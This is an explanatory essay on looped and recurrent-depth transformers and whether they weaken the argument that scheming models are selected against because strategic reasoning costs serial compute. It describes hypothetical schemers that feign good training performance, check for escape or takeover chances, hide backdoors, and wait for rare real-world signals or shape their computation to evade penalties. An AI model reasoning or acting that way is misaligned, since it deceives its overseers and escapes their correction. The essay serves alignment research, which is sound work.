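# Looped and recurrent-depth transformers and the speed argument against scheming

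## The speed argument against scheming and the fixed depth it assumes

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), which pass through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the layer below. In a standard transformer, every layer has its own parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A looped, or recurrent-depth, transformer applies one block of layers several times for each token, so it computes for longer without more parameters. The design reached the general press in September 2026, when Fortune (2026) relayed a report by the technology publication The Information that OpenAI's model Astra uses recurrent depth. Most of the worry that followed was about monitoring, since the steps inside a loop leave no text to read. Looping also matters to the older question of whether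 training will produce models that scheme, because one argument that it won't depends on transformers having little time to compute.

### What a schemer has to work out

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses the word schemer for a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later, for goals of its own. A schemer knows that it is in training and what training rewards. It wants something beyond the episode, the period whose consequences training can reward or punish, and has concluded that performing well now is the way to get it. Usually it reaches this conclusion because it wants to protect its goals. Gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to improve performance, might rewrite the goals of a model that performed badly, whereas a model that performs well may keep its goals until it can act on them. In a toy case Carlsmith borrows from Evan Hubinger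 and colleagues, a robot that wants to reach location B goes to location A during training, then heads for B once the threat of modification has passed.

The worry about scheming rests largely on how many goals could lead to it. A model that performs well because it wants exactly what its trainers reward needs one quite specific goal, and so does a model that wants the reward itself. But almost any long-term goal could lead a model to scheme, whether it concerns paperclips or human happiness. Carlsmith put the chance of a schemer at about 25% for goal-directed models that understand their situation and are trained by ordinary methods. Counting goals leaves out the selection that training applies, however, and he illustrates its importance with an invented figure. If there were 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent could halve the number of candidates,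 a hundred extra steps would overcome the imbalance, which is not many in a large training run. Even a modest pressure against schemers could therefore matter a lot, provided training really exerts it. The speed argument proposes one such pressure. A schemer has to reason about matters that other well-performing models can ignore, which uses computation that could have gone into the task.

Carlsmith separates three kinds of extra reasoning that scheming can require. A schemer has to decide to perform well in training by reasoning backwards from its distant goal to the usefulness of a high score now. It also has to check reliably whether the time to escape or take over has come, even though its overseers may stage false opportunities to catch it. Finally, it may undermine its overseers early, for instance by hiding backdoors in the code it writes or holding back on safety research, and it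 then has to hide what it did.

Deciding to scheme, checking for a chance to act, and early undermining require very different amounts of computation. Carlsmith thinks a capable model could quite easily notice that scheming serves its goals, and it might store that conclusion instead of deriving it each time. Checking takes more computation, at least for models only somewhat better than humans, and the model may have to do it repeatedly. He compares it to judging the right moment for a coup in a state where the police watch everyone, control much of the news and keep laying traps. Early undermining takes the most, since the model must commit sabotage under supervision without being caught. Similarly, a spy on the Manhattan Project who only feigned loyalty had an easier job than one who tried to wreck the work. But a schemer doesn't have to undermine anything early, and can behave exactly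 like a reward-seeking model until a clear opportunity appears. Deciding and checking are part of any form of scheming, and together can be called strategic reasoning.

How much extra reasoning scheming takes depends on the gap in ability between the deceiver and the deceived. A murderer has to invent an alibi and keep it consistent, while an innocent suspect only has to remember where he was. Yet people often deceive each other successfully, and Carlsmith suspects that those who expect scheming to take little extra reasoning are picturing models far cleverer than their overseers, like an adult playing a bluffing game against children.

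### Serial steps and the forward pass

Whether extra reasoning displaces anything depends on whether it can be done in parallel. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill in many blanks independently and at the same time. In a hard one, each blank depends on others, so extra processors don't help, even if the hard puzzle takes no more total computation than many easy ones. A serial step is an operation that must wait for the result of the one before it. Depth is the number of serial steps on the longest path from input to output, and width is the amount of work done in parallel.

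A transformer is very wide but only modestly deep. It produces each token in one forward pass, in which the tokens so far go through each layer once and the model then predicts the next token. Within a layer, attention gathers information from the other tokens, and then a small network processes each token separately. Both steps do many multiplications in parallel. But layer 40 cannot start on a token until layer 39 has finished with it, and layer 40's output cannot go back to layer 39 during the same pass. Because the designer sets the number of layers before training, easy and hard tokens get the same number of serial steps.

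Models usually get past this limit with chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning they write as text before their answer. Each written token becomes input to the next pass, so the limit applies to each token, not the whole answer. In a standard transformer, any serial reasoning too long for one pass therefore has to go through text that people can read. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) build on this fact in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* and name recurrence as a change that would remove this requirement, because a recurrent network can do long serial reasoning in its internal activations.

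Looping is one way to add such recurrence. A looped transformer runs a shared block of layers r times, so its effective depth (the number of layer applications per token) is the number of layers in the block times r, plus any layers outside the block. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) gives the example of a developer replacing a 120-layer model with two passes through the same 60 layers. The depth stays the same, and the layers need about half as many parameters. The developer could also run the 60 layers ten times, for an effective depth of 600.

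Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, gives some support to the idea that fixed depth constrains thinking. Liu and colleagues draw on proofs that networks of fixed depth and manageable width can solve only problems that parallelise well. Most theorists believe that some problems do not. If they are right, such networks cannot solve those problems in general. Extra width can sometimes replace depth, but the network must often be exponentially wider. Theorists believe that planning a sequence of actions, where each action changes the situation for the next, does not parallelise well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single forward pass.

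The theorems don't rule out scheming by a standard transformer between one token and the next, because they concern worst cases and inputs of growing size. Liu and colleagues point out that a parallel method may still solve most instances that come up in practice, or approximate the solution closely enough. Strategic reasoning of about ten steps would also fit into any large model. The speed argument requires only the weaker claim that these steps fit but displace other computation.

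### The calculation

Carlsmith put rough numbers on this, using a kind of argument that he credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He imagines a purely feedforward model, one in which information only moves up the stack, with 1,000 layers and fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input. He supposes that the decision to perform well takes at least ten steps, leaving the checks aside, and that the model does nothing towards its reward until those steps are over. Strategic reasoning then takes

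10 ÷ 10,000 = 0.1%

of the compute that could have gone into earning reward.

The figure of 0.1% comes from ten out of 10,000 steps, whereas ten out of 1,000 layers would be 1%. It therefore assumes that a layer contains about ten steps, one after another. Layers do contain several dependent operations, but how many depends on what one counts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count nine serial steps in a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The lower hidden layer takes two steps, a multiplication and then a simple function applied to the result. The upper one takes four: a multiplication, two rounds of addition to sum four products in pairs, and the function again. The output takes three.

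Large models have much longer sums, and adding up n numbers in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds. For a standard transformer Sheffield and colleagues arrive at roughly

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, S the number of tokens in the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. With d = 4,096 and S = 131,072 this gives 82 steps per layer, or 82,000 for a thousand layers. Ten of those would be about 0.01%. But a step on this count is a single operation on two numbers, and no model decides anything in ten additions. If a step of reasoning needs a whole layer, the share is back at 1%. Carlsmith's 0.1% lies between the two, and it is best to treat it as a guess at the order of magnitude.

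His other choices favour the schemer, if anything. At least ten steps out of fewer than 10,000 is more than 0.1%. A depth of 1,000 layers is also generous. He notes that GPT-4 supposedly has about 120 layers, which at ten steps per layer would raise the share to about 0.8%.

Simplicity could favour scheming, which weighs against the speed argument. Many goals lead to scheming, so training could pick the one that takes the fewest parameters to store and use the saved parameters for something else. Carlsmith estimates an upper limit on this saving. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters devotes at most 1% of them to concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes up at most a million parameters on average, or 0.0001% of the total. Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty to pass for honest. It saves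 only the difference between aiming its behaviour at one stored concept and aiming it at another. If the model has 2^50 concepts to choose from, 50 bits are enough to single out any of them, so at one parameter per bit the saving is at most 50 parameters.

Taking the larger figure, a schemer gives up 0.1% of its compute to save 0.0001% of its parameters. Carlsmith sees no reason why training would favor that tradeoff. But the comparison depends on how many parameters a serial step is worth, which he doesn't know and invites readers more familiar with the architectures to estimate. This is hard to measure in a standard transformer because each new layer adds both parameters and serial steps. Looped models can add serial steps without adding parameters, so studies of how their performance scales can estimate how many parameters an extra loop is worth.

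A further gap lies between the share of compute and the harm it does. The speed penalty is the loss or reward that a model forgoes by spending serial steps on strategic reasoning instead of the task. Write V(N) for the reward a model earns when it spends N serial steps on the task. A schemer that diverts k of them forgoes

V(N) − V(N − k).

The fraction of reward lost equals k/N only if reward grows in proportion to the number of steps, which would be surprising. The fraction is far below 0.1% if the last few steps of a pass add almost nothing, and far above 0.1% if the task fails without every step.

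### Two readings of the penalty

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways speed could influence what training produces. On the "contributors to reward" reading, training selects only for reward, and speed matters because steps used for scheming are not available for the task. On the "extra criteria" reading, training favours fast computation for its own sake. This preference would be part of training's inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning procedure settle on one solution over another for reasons other than the data.

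The readings lead to different conclusions when a model has more steps than its task needs. Suppose it finishes the task well before the last layer and uses the remaining layers to look for a chance to escape. If only reward counts, the extra computation doesn't put the model at a disadvantage. If training also favors short computations, the schemer is still at a disadvantage, and adding more steps would not necessarily help it. A designer can also build this preference into the training loss with a ponder cost, which penalizes every step the model takes. Such a penalty can hold down the average number of steps without limiting the maximum.

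Carlsmith reasonably leans towards predicting from reward. Everyone agrees that training selects for reward, while he introduces the intrinsic preference for speed with a "perhaps". He compares the situation to predicting which house someone will buy when we know that they search hard for the lowest price and also have other criteria that we understand poorly, so price is the better guide. Hubinger argued to him that the two readings are different ways of looking at the same question, but Carlsmith was not convinced that the distinction makes no difference. It clearly matters for looping, because more loops can change how much a step contributes to the task but leave open whether training has a separate preference for fewer loops.

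### What the calculation leaves out

In 2023, Carlsmith described his figures as "very initial and hazy" and listed kinds of model they might not fit. One was models with more recurrent processing, a category that includes looped transformers.

Carlsmith also allows that a model might do its strategic reasoning in parallel with the serial work that earns reward. The ten steps would then add no delay and would use only some extra width, which a transformer has plenty of. Or the model might store the conclusion that performing well is in its interest, so that it need not reach it again on every pass. Carlsmith's partial answer to this second possibility is that a stored conclusion takes up room, much as parameters do, and so makes the schemer less simple. Neither possibility depends on looping, so if either holds, the speed penalty is smaller than 0.1% even in ordinary transformers.

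The most general qualification is that small differences in speed matter less when training has more slack, meaning inefficiency that it fails to remove. Carlsmith compares low slack to a financial firm that fires anyone who falls behind on profits, and high slack to one where employees need to make money only now and then. He guesses that pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, currently has less slack than the reinforcement learning that follows it, and that developers may be able to reduce slack by training for longer on more data. Differences of 0.1% could easily be outweighed by incidental factors such as how early a developer stops training. They may matter more near the beginning of training, when a weaker model has less computation to spare and a long-term plan uses a larger share of it. His best guess is that scheming's disadvantage in speed outweighs its advantage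 in simplicity, though both could be too small to affect the result.

Developers could try to make the penalty larger by putting models under time pressure, limiting their compute, or forcing them to plan in readable text. Looping has the opposite effect. Carlsmith reports Hubinger's view that larger models offer more computation and so let simple algorithms run for longer, which makes training favor simplicity more and speed less. A loop adds running time without adding parameters, so if Hubinger is right about size, looping should shift the balance further towards simplicity.

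### When serial compute stops being scarce

The claim that loops make serial compute plentiful, and that the speed argument therefore no longer applies, is ambiguous. "Plentiful" can mean at least three things here, and each needs different evidence.

A model that can run its block again has no fixed number of serial steps per token, as a description of the architecture is enough to establish. Removing this cap does not by itself remove the speed penalty on scheming. If scheming takes ten steps, for example, those steps are a smaller share of a larger total, but a scheming model still has ten fewer steps for the task whenever the task can use all of them.

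A stronger claim is that an extra step has almost no downside, which could mean that it adds little compute for the developer or that the model gives up little reward by using it for something other than the task. Each loop does add compute, because applying a layer again takes about as many operations as applying a new one. Looping saves only parameters. But the model forgoes reward only if the step would have been useful for the task, so a loop can take a lot of compute and still add so little to performance that the model loses nothing by using it for something else. Testing this requires measuring how performance changes with the number of loops, which means estimating the slope of V.

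The speed penalty for strategic reasoning might also be real but too small for training to select against. This depends as much on slack as on architecture, and it can happen even if the cap remains. A penalty of 0.1% may already be below the threshold in a standard transformer, in which case the speed argument offered little protection to begin with and looping takes little away. If training is strict enough to select against a 0.1% penalty, looping weakens the argument only to the extent that it brings the penalty down towards the threshold or below it.

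## Adaptive computation time and the Universal Transformer: a charge for every step

*Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) introduced a way for a network to vary how many steps it computes on each input, with a penalty for every step, the original "ponder cost". The penalty is there because, as Graves notes, a network without a limit tends to compute for as long as it can, which delays its predictions and the errors that come with them. This is the clearest case of a training method that lifts the cap on serial steps but still penalizes their use.

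### How the network learns to stop

Graves applied adaptive computation time (ACT) to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a state (a list of numbers) from each item to the next. An ordinary recurrent network updates its state once per item. With ACT, it can update the state several times before moving on, using the same parameters each time. A flag in the input distinguishes the first update for an item from later ones.

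After each update, an extra output called the halting unit computes a number between 0 and 1 from the state. The network adds up these values and stops at the first step where the total reaches 1 − ε. Graves set ε to 0.01, so the network can stop after one step if the first value is at least 0.99.

Every step also produces a provisional output, and the final output is a weighted average of them. Each step before the last has its own halting value as its weight. The last step receives the remainder, which is whatever brings the weights to exactly 1. The network averages its states in the same way before it passes them on. Suppose the halting values are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7:

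| Step | Halting value | Running total | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

The total passes 0.99 at the third step, so the number of steps N is 3 and the remainder R is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The ponder cost for the item is N + R = 3.6. Training then minimises

task loss + τ × ponder cost,

with both terms summed over the sequence. The constant τ converts computation into units of error. At τ = 0.01, the item in the example adds 0.036 to the loss.

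The cost includes the remainder R because gradient descent works only if the cost has a slope, and the step count N is a whole number that stays constant and then jumps. Graves treats N as fixed and takes the gradient through R alone. Raising the first halting value from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the remainder to 0.5 and the cost to 3.5. Raising the third value has no effect, because the remainder replaces it. If training keeps raising the early values, the network eventually stops after two steps. With first values of 0.1 and 0.88 it takes three steps at a cost of 3.02, and with 0.1 and 0.89 it takes two at a cost of 2.9, a drop that the gradient doesn't include.

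Raising an early halting value also moves weight in the output from the last step to an earlier one, so training has to weigh the saving against the damage. Write L_n for the task loss that the output of step n would earn alone, and L_N for the loss at the last step. If the loss changes in proportion to the weights, and one ignores effects on later items, moving a small weight w from the last step back to step n changes the total by

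w × (L_n − L_N − τ).

The network therefore learns to stop earlier whenever the last step lowers the task loss by less than τ. At τ = 0.01, for example, it learns to skip a final step that would lower the task loss by only 0.004.

However, the gradient understates the penalty for long computations. The saving in this expression is τ whether one step or nine lie between step n and the last. Suppose ten consecutive steps lower the task loss by 5τ, but only once the last one is complete. They add a penalty of about 10τ, so the total loss would be lower without them. But at each of the earlier steps, the gradient includes a benefit of 5τ from continuing and a saving of only τ from stopping, so it favors continuing.

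### What different prices did

Graves trained twenty networks for each of several values of the time penalty τ, from 0.0001 upwards, on four artificial tasks. In one task, the network received 64 numbers at once and had to determine whether the count of ones was odd or even. Networks without ACT were wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With ACT and τ at 0.03 or below, the mean error was under 5%. Another task required chains of up to ten logical operations. The error rate on this task fell from about 20% without ACT to almost zero with τ up to 0.01. At higher values of τ, the networks used only one step per item and did no better than networks without ACT.

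A time penalty (τ) that is too high removes useful steps, and one that is too low leaves useless steps in place. On the odd-or-even task, networks with a low τ reached correct solutions, but their running times varied widely. On the logic task, some networks took more than ten steps to evaluate a single operation. Those networks had training slack, because they kept computing after solving the problem. When adding long numbers, the networks with the highest penalties used close to one step per digit, which is about what an efficient method needs.

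The result most relevant to scheming comes from a fifth task, predicting the next character of Wikipedia text. ACT hardly improved accuracy here, but a network trained at τ = 0.006 used extra steps at spaces, commas and full stops, where a new word or clause was about to begin. It did not use them on long identification numbers, which no amount of computation could have predicted. A penalty on steps can evidently teach a network not to use extra computation where it would not help.

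Networks can also learn to avoid the penalty. In a footnote, Graves describes a variant that penalised the expected number of steps, treating the halting values as chances of stopping. The networks learned to "cheat" by setting the first value just below the threshold, keeping the next ones at zero, and stopping much later. If the first value is 0.98 and the tenth is 0.5, for example, the expected number of steps is less than 1.2, though the network runs for ten. The final step has very little weight in the average, but the networks made its numbers large enough to dominate the output. Gradient descent produced this behaviour, without any strategy on the networks' part, because the penalty didn't match the amount of computation they performed.

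### The Universal Transformer

*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) brought adaptive halting to the transformer. The paper's looped transformer replaces the stack of layers with one shared block and can run for a fixed number of loops or with adaptive halting.

With halting, each position keeps its own running total and stops independently. The model copies a stopped position's state forward unchanged so that positions still running can attend to it. Looping ends when all positions have stopped or the model reaches a set maximum number of steps. Because the block is shared, the number of loops can grow with the length of the input. Dehghani and colleagues argue that, with enough memory, such a model can carry out any computation, unlike a standard transformer, whose depth is fixed.

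"Universal Transformers" tested the model on bAbI, a set of twenty kinds of question about short stories, such as where an apple was before someone took it to the bathroom. Trained on all twenty with the larger data set, a standard transformer had an average error of 22.1% and failed twelve tasks. The Universal Transformer had an average error of 0.47% with a fixed number of loops and 0.29% with halting, and failed none. These results are the best of ten runs each. Averaged over its ten runs, the halting version's error was 1.12%.

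The halting model also used more loops on harder questions. Dehghani and colleagues found that it averaged 2.3 loops per position for questions that depend on one fact in the story, 3.1 for two facts and 3.8 for three. Even in the three-fact stories, many positions stopped after one or two loops and only a few continued. Chaining the facts together required more serial computation, but the model did little of it on irrelevant sentences.

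Penalizing steps also seems to have helped on LAMBADA, a test where the model must use earlier sentences to predict the last word of a passage. Scores are in perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the right word a higher probability. A version with six fixed loops scored 319, while the halting version scored 142 and averaged 8.2 loops. The extra loops don't seem to explain all of the improvement, because fixed versions with eight and nine loops scored 202 and 239. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that the incentive to take fewer steps on some words keeps the model from overfitting. In translation, however, halting made results slightly worse. The paper gives no value for τ, so its penalty per loop can't be compared with the penalties that Graves tried.

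### A prior in place of a price

Much of the difficulty with ACT was in choosing τ, and Graves found the results quite sensitive to it. To address this, *PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) treats the halting value as the probability of stopping at a step, given that the network has not already stopped. Halting values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 give a 10% chance of stopping at the first step, 27% at the second and 44.1% at the third, with 18.9% left for later steps. During training, PonderNet averages the losses of the different steps with these weights, whereas ACT averages their outputs. The trick with oversized numbers no longer works, because a first step with a weight of 0.98 leaves a total weight of only 0.02 for the losses of all later steps.

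The penalty also changes. The designer chooses a prior, a guess at how likely the network is to stop at each step, and training penalises the network for departing from it. The prior has a single setting, λ, and its average number of steps is 1/λ. Banino and colleagues say that they do not explicitly minimise the number of steps. Yet if one writes out their penalty, which is a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another), it equals

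(average steps − 1) × ln(1/(1 − λ)) − entropy + a constant,

where entropy measures how widely the stopping times are spread. A price per step is still in there. Multiplied by the weight of 0.01 that they used, and with λ = 0.1, it comes to about 0.001 nats per step, a nat being the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural ones. The entropy term works against it by rewarding a network that sometimes runs long.

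On the odd-or-even task, PonderNet failed only when the prior allowed roughly one step. With a prior of ten steps, it settled at about three. PonderNet networks trained on inputs with up to 48 relevant elements also solved inputs with 49 to 96 almost perfectly, increasing their computation to about five steps, while ACT stayed at chance. Banino and colleagues report that their method solved bAbI in 1,658 steps, compared with 10,161 for the Universal Transformer. When training penalizes the average number of steps, the number a network predicts can still differ somewhat from the number it takes. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) defines the two separately for looped models with this kind of halting.

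### What a charge does to strategic reasoning

In Carlsmith's calculation, a schemer has to take k steps away from the task. A schemer with adaptive halting can instead do the whole task and add k steps for strategic reasoning, which raises its training loss by τk without changing its performance on the task. This usually raises the loss less than diverting steps would. Training extends the work on the task until another step would lower the task loss by only about τ, and earlier steps normally lower it by more, so diverting k of them would raise the loss by at least τk. With a ponder cost, the speed penalty is therefore about τk, and the developer sets its size.

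How strongly the penalty on each step selects against a schemer depends on what the steps do. A step that only checks whether it is time to act doesn't reduce the task loss during training, so nothing offsets its penalty. The step in which a schemer decides to perform well is harder to remove. If the schemer would stop trying without it, deleting the step makes performance collapse, and gradient descent, which follows the effects of small changes, will keep it. The penalty can still favour a model that reaches the same behaviour in fewer steps. This could be a model that works on the task without needing a reason, or a schemer that has stored the conclusion that it should perform well.

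The time penalty τ is added for each application of a block, however much computation happens inside it. Reasoning adds no penalty if it runs in parallel with task computation in a step the model needs anyway. Training removes strategic reasoning that lowers task loss by less than τ only if that reasoning needs a step of its own.

Some alignment researchers have proposed penalising computation to discourage deception. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, a forum post, argues for this by comparing three hypothetical programs. An honest program stores a good proxy for its training objective and pursues that. A simple deceptive program stores only a simple goal of its own, so in every episode it must work out again that it has to pass training and what training rewards. A fast deceptive program behaves like the honest one unless a stored test indicates that it is in the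 real world, such as whether anyone has published the factors of a number too large to factorise with present methods.

The simple deceptive program needs less storage than the honest one but more time, so a strong enough penalty on time favors the honest one. The post argues that looking up a fact generally takes less time than deriving it again, since a search has to consider wrong answers before finding the right one. The fast deceptive program is slower than the honest one only by the time its test takes, and more complex only by the space the test occupies. In the post's terms, it loses narrowly on both counts, which is enough if training is perfectly strict. In a looped network, though, a quick test would probably fit inside a loop that runs anyway, so it would incur no time penalty and have only the slight disadvantage in complexity. A ponder cost is therefore much better at discouraging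 a schemer that keeps deliberating than one that waits for a signal.

Memory weakens the speed penalty in the same way. If a model can store information outside its parameters between episodes, it can work out its strategy once and reuse it in later episodes. The post acknowledges that the penalty may then exert no effective pressure, and recommends avoiding such memory.

Any strong penalty on computation steps may also select for worse models. Hubinger has argued that picking the fastest model that fits the data gives models that generalise badly. His evidence is that networks just large enough to fit their training data perform worse on new data than both smaller and much larger ones. But that evidence uses network size as a proxy for running time, and a looped network can run for longer without getting larger. On varied tasks, the fastest program may also be one that searches for other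 programs and picks the simplest that works. Selecting for speed would then bring back selection for simplicity within that program, along with simple goals that lead to deception. Nobody has shown that this happens in trained networks, but there is no known method for ruling it out.

### Limits on the maximum and limits on the average

Two kinds of speed limit appear in the same discussions. A maximum limit caps the computation a model may use on any one input. An average-case limit favours the model that uses the least computation on average across the training inputs. A developer can impose a maximum by starting with very few loops and adding more only until the model performs well enough. A ponder cost is an average-case limit, and Graves combined it with a maximum, usually 100 steps, that his trained networks never came near.

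A limit on the maximum number of steps leaves a schemer as many spare steps on easy inputs as a fixed stack of layers does. The average-case limit was meant to remove these spare steps, because an unneeded loop on an easy input raises the average as much as any other loop.

A limit on the average number of loops does little to restrict computation on rare inputs. Suppose a model runs 50 extra loops on one input in a million and behaves normally on the rest. At τ = 0.01, this adds 0.01 × 50 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.0000005, to its average loss, which is probably far too little to detect during training. On the rare input itself, the full penalty of 0.5 applies, and the gradient pushes against the extra loops. How much this matters depends on how often training includes such inputs. If they never come up, as may well be true of a real chance to escape, the penalty never applies. An average limit therefore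 permits strategic reasoning on rare inputs, provided that the model can recognise them with little computation. A maximum limit would still restrict the model in those cases, which is a reason to use both.

The evidence is mixed on whether a network that learned to stop early would run long on an unfamiliar input. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, Chen (2026) trained a small Universal Transformer with ACT and a ponder cost to say whether a path connects two points in a graph. Training included paths of up to five links. The model averaged about 3 steps at the two endpoints for a single link, but only about 4.5 for paths of eight to twelve links, where its accuracy fell to chance. The step count understates how far information can travel, since points that are still running pass it on, and the model did solve six-link paths with about 4.3 steps. On nested logical expressions, however, the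 learned number of steps was close to what the harder problems needed, and PonderNet also increased its steps on longer inputs.

Chen concludes that learned halting becomes tuned to the training data, and prefers to let the user set the number of steps. If habits of stopping early usually carry over beyond training, they would hinder a schemer that needed a long computation at its first real opportunity. These models have around a million parameters or fewer and no meaningful goals, so the results can't establish how a capable model would behave.

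An already deceptive model might also protect its extra loops by leaving an essential part of the task until last. Stopping early would then spoil the answer, so the gradient would favor keeping every loop, including those spent on something else. The model would still have a higher loss than an honest one, but training couldn't reach the honest model simply by cutting loops from the end.

### Whether recent looped models keep the charge

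Most recent work on looped language models has dropped the ponder cost or reduced its role. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) describes a broad trend of leaving ACT out of later versions of the Universal Transformer. One reason is that models are still sensitive to τ, the weight of the ponder cost. *LT2* (2026), which presents a faster looped design, fixes the number of loops throughout pre-training. It reports that a small change in τ can switch a model from stopping after one loop on every token to always running the maximum number. Letting tokens stop at different times also uses hardware inefficiently.

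*Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026) includes an optional charge for looping but sets it to zero in most experiments. In its models, which have about 200 million parameters, the expected number of loops began to rise quickly only once the task loss had fallen below about 3.3, whereas Graves's account of uncharged networks might suggest that they would loop as much as possible from the start. Even without a charge, a network may leave loops unused until it has learned enough to benefit from them.

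A few designs still penalize each loop. *AdaPonderLM* (2026) learns during pre-training how many times to process each token, and *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) lists it among the models with a ponder penalty. *RD-ViT* (2026), a looped model that outlines parts of the heart in medical images, uses a ponder penalty with a weight of 0.01. Over training, its average fell from about 2.6 loops to 1.4, out of a maximum of eight, but it still used three or four at the boundaries between structures.

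Other models build the penalty for extra loops into the stopping rule. *RecurTrace* (2026) trains a halting unit to continue only if some deeper loop would lower the loss by more than 0.01, and Ouro, a looped language model, refines its exit gate based on how much an extra loop helps. A margin that acts only on the halting unit can cut off loops that no longer help the task, but it gives the looped block no incentive to finish sooner. The effect may go further if the gate and the block are trained together, because the gate then also influences which depths receive supervision, as *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) points out. According to *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (2026), Huginn, a looped language model released in 2025, did not learn to adapt its computation in training.

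## Huginn: a model trained to loop with no charge per step

Huginn is a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters that Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) presented in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. They trained it on about 800 billion tokens with an average of 32 loops. The training loss measures only how well the model predicts the next token. It includes no penalty for each loop, so any pressure to compute quickly has to come from how training sets the number of loops.

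### A depth of 132 from eight layers

Huginn has eight distinct layers in a 2-4-2 layout. Two layers form the prelude, which turns each token into a list of 5,280 numbers. The next four form the shared block, the only part that loops. The last two form the coda, which turns the final state into a prediction. For a text x and r loops, the model computes

e = P(x)

s₀ = random numbers

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1, 2, …, r

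p = C(s_r),

where P is the prelude, R the shared block and C the coda. The state s changes with every loop, e stays the same, and p gives the probability of each possible next token. The effective depth is 2 + 4r + 2 layers, or 132 layers at 32 loops. The shared block holds about 1.5 billion parameters, so a standard transformer doing the same computation would need roughly 50 billion.

Every loop receives e again alongside the latest state. Geiping and colleagues compare this to gradient descent, which uses the data at every step to improve its answer. Starting from random numbers encourages the model to reach the same result from any starting point. The team also tried giving the block the loop number as an input, but those models could not benefit from more loops than they had trained with. Huginn's block therefore receives no loop number, and only the state carries information about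 its progress.

### How training sets the number of loops

Geiping and colleagues randomly vary the number of loops between training steps so that users can later choose how many loops the model runs. For each step, they draw a rate from a log-normal distribution (a skewed bell curve) with an average of 32, draw a whole number from a Poisson distribution with that rate, and add one. By this formula, half of all steps use fewer than 30 loops, about one in seven use 16 or fewer, and about 1.5% use eight or fewer, while a few use far more than 32. Every sequence in a step gets the same number of loops, whether it is easy or hard.

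To save memory, training backpropagates through only the last eight loops. With 32 loops, the first 24 run forwards as usual, but no gradient flows back through them. Their parameters still change because all loops share the same ones. The prelude also gets a gradient at every training step because its output enters every loop.

Training with random loop counts doesn't guarantee that a model will use its loops. In Geiping and colleagues' first attempt at full scale, the model's state became the same for every token, and training stalled. In the second attempt, the block learned early on to ignore the incoming state, and predictions were equally good with one loop or 32. The third run, with different normalisation inside the layers and a lower learning rate, produced Huginn.

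### Where extra loops stop helping

Geiping and colleagues tested the finished model with different numbers of loops. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on multiple-choice tests of science facts (SciQ), school science (ARC-Easy), physical common sense (PIQA), working out what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande) and knowledge of many exam subjects (MMLU).

| Loops | SciQ | ARC-Easy | PIQA | WinoGrande | MMLU |
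|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| 1 | 47.1 | 34.9 | 55.3 | 49.4 | 23.6 |
| 4 | 84.8 | 57.2 | 65.1 | 55.2 | 23.3 |
| 8 | 91.5 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 55.6 | 24.9 |
| 16 | 93.6 | 68.4 | 74.0 | 57.8 | 29.2 |
| 32 | 93.5 | 69.9 | 76.2 | 59.4 | 31.4 |

Huginn's score on SciQ stops improving by 16 loops, and its score on ARC-Easy rises only 1.5 points between 16 and 32. On MMLU, the model starts to do better than guessing somewhere between eight and 16 loops and is still improving at 32. On HellaSwag, where it picks the most likely continuation of a passage, it comes close to its best score at eight loops. It benefits from more loops when writing code and solving GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In a small test of addition, Huginn could add several two- or three-digit numbers with any consistency only when it ran more than 16 loops.

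Huginn also benefits from more loops when the prompt contains more worked examples. On the harder ARC questions, accuracy levels off after 8 to 12 loops with no examples, after about 20 with one example, and after about 32 with 25 to 50 examples. A model working from a long prompt may therefore have fewer loops beyond what the task needs than the same model answering the question alone.

Huginn needs its early loops to perform well. Between 180 billion and 800 billion training tokens, its ARC-Easy score rose from 53.6% to 69.9% with 32 loops but by less than a point with one loop, so nearly all of the gain required repeated loops. Geiping and colleagues also trained a matching model that passes through the block once. After 180 billion tokens, that model solved 1.8% of GSM8K problems and Huginn solved 9.0%, both with written reasoning. The single-pass model used much less computation per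 token, though, so the gap doesn't show that looping is a better use of compute than adding layers.

Huginn can stop looping early with a simple rule, although it wasn't trained to do so. After each loop, the rule compares the new prediction with the last one and stops when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them falls below 0.0005. On a test of conversation, this changed the average score from 5.66 to 5.56, well within the standard error of about 0.39. Tokens in high-school maths questions stopped sooner than most, and those in questions about moral scenarios took about 3.5 loops more. Ordinary next-token training thus produced a model that finishes some tokens in fewer loops than others, even though each training step ran the same number of loops on every token.

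### Whether the loops are steps of reasoning

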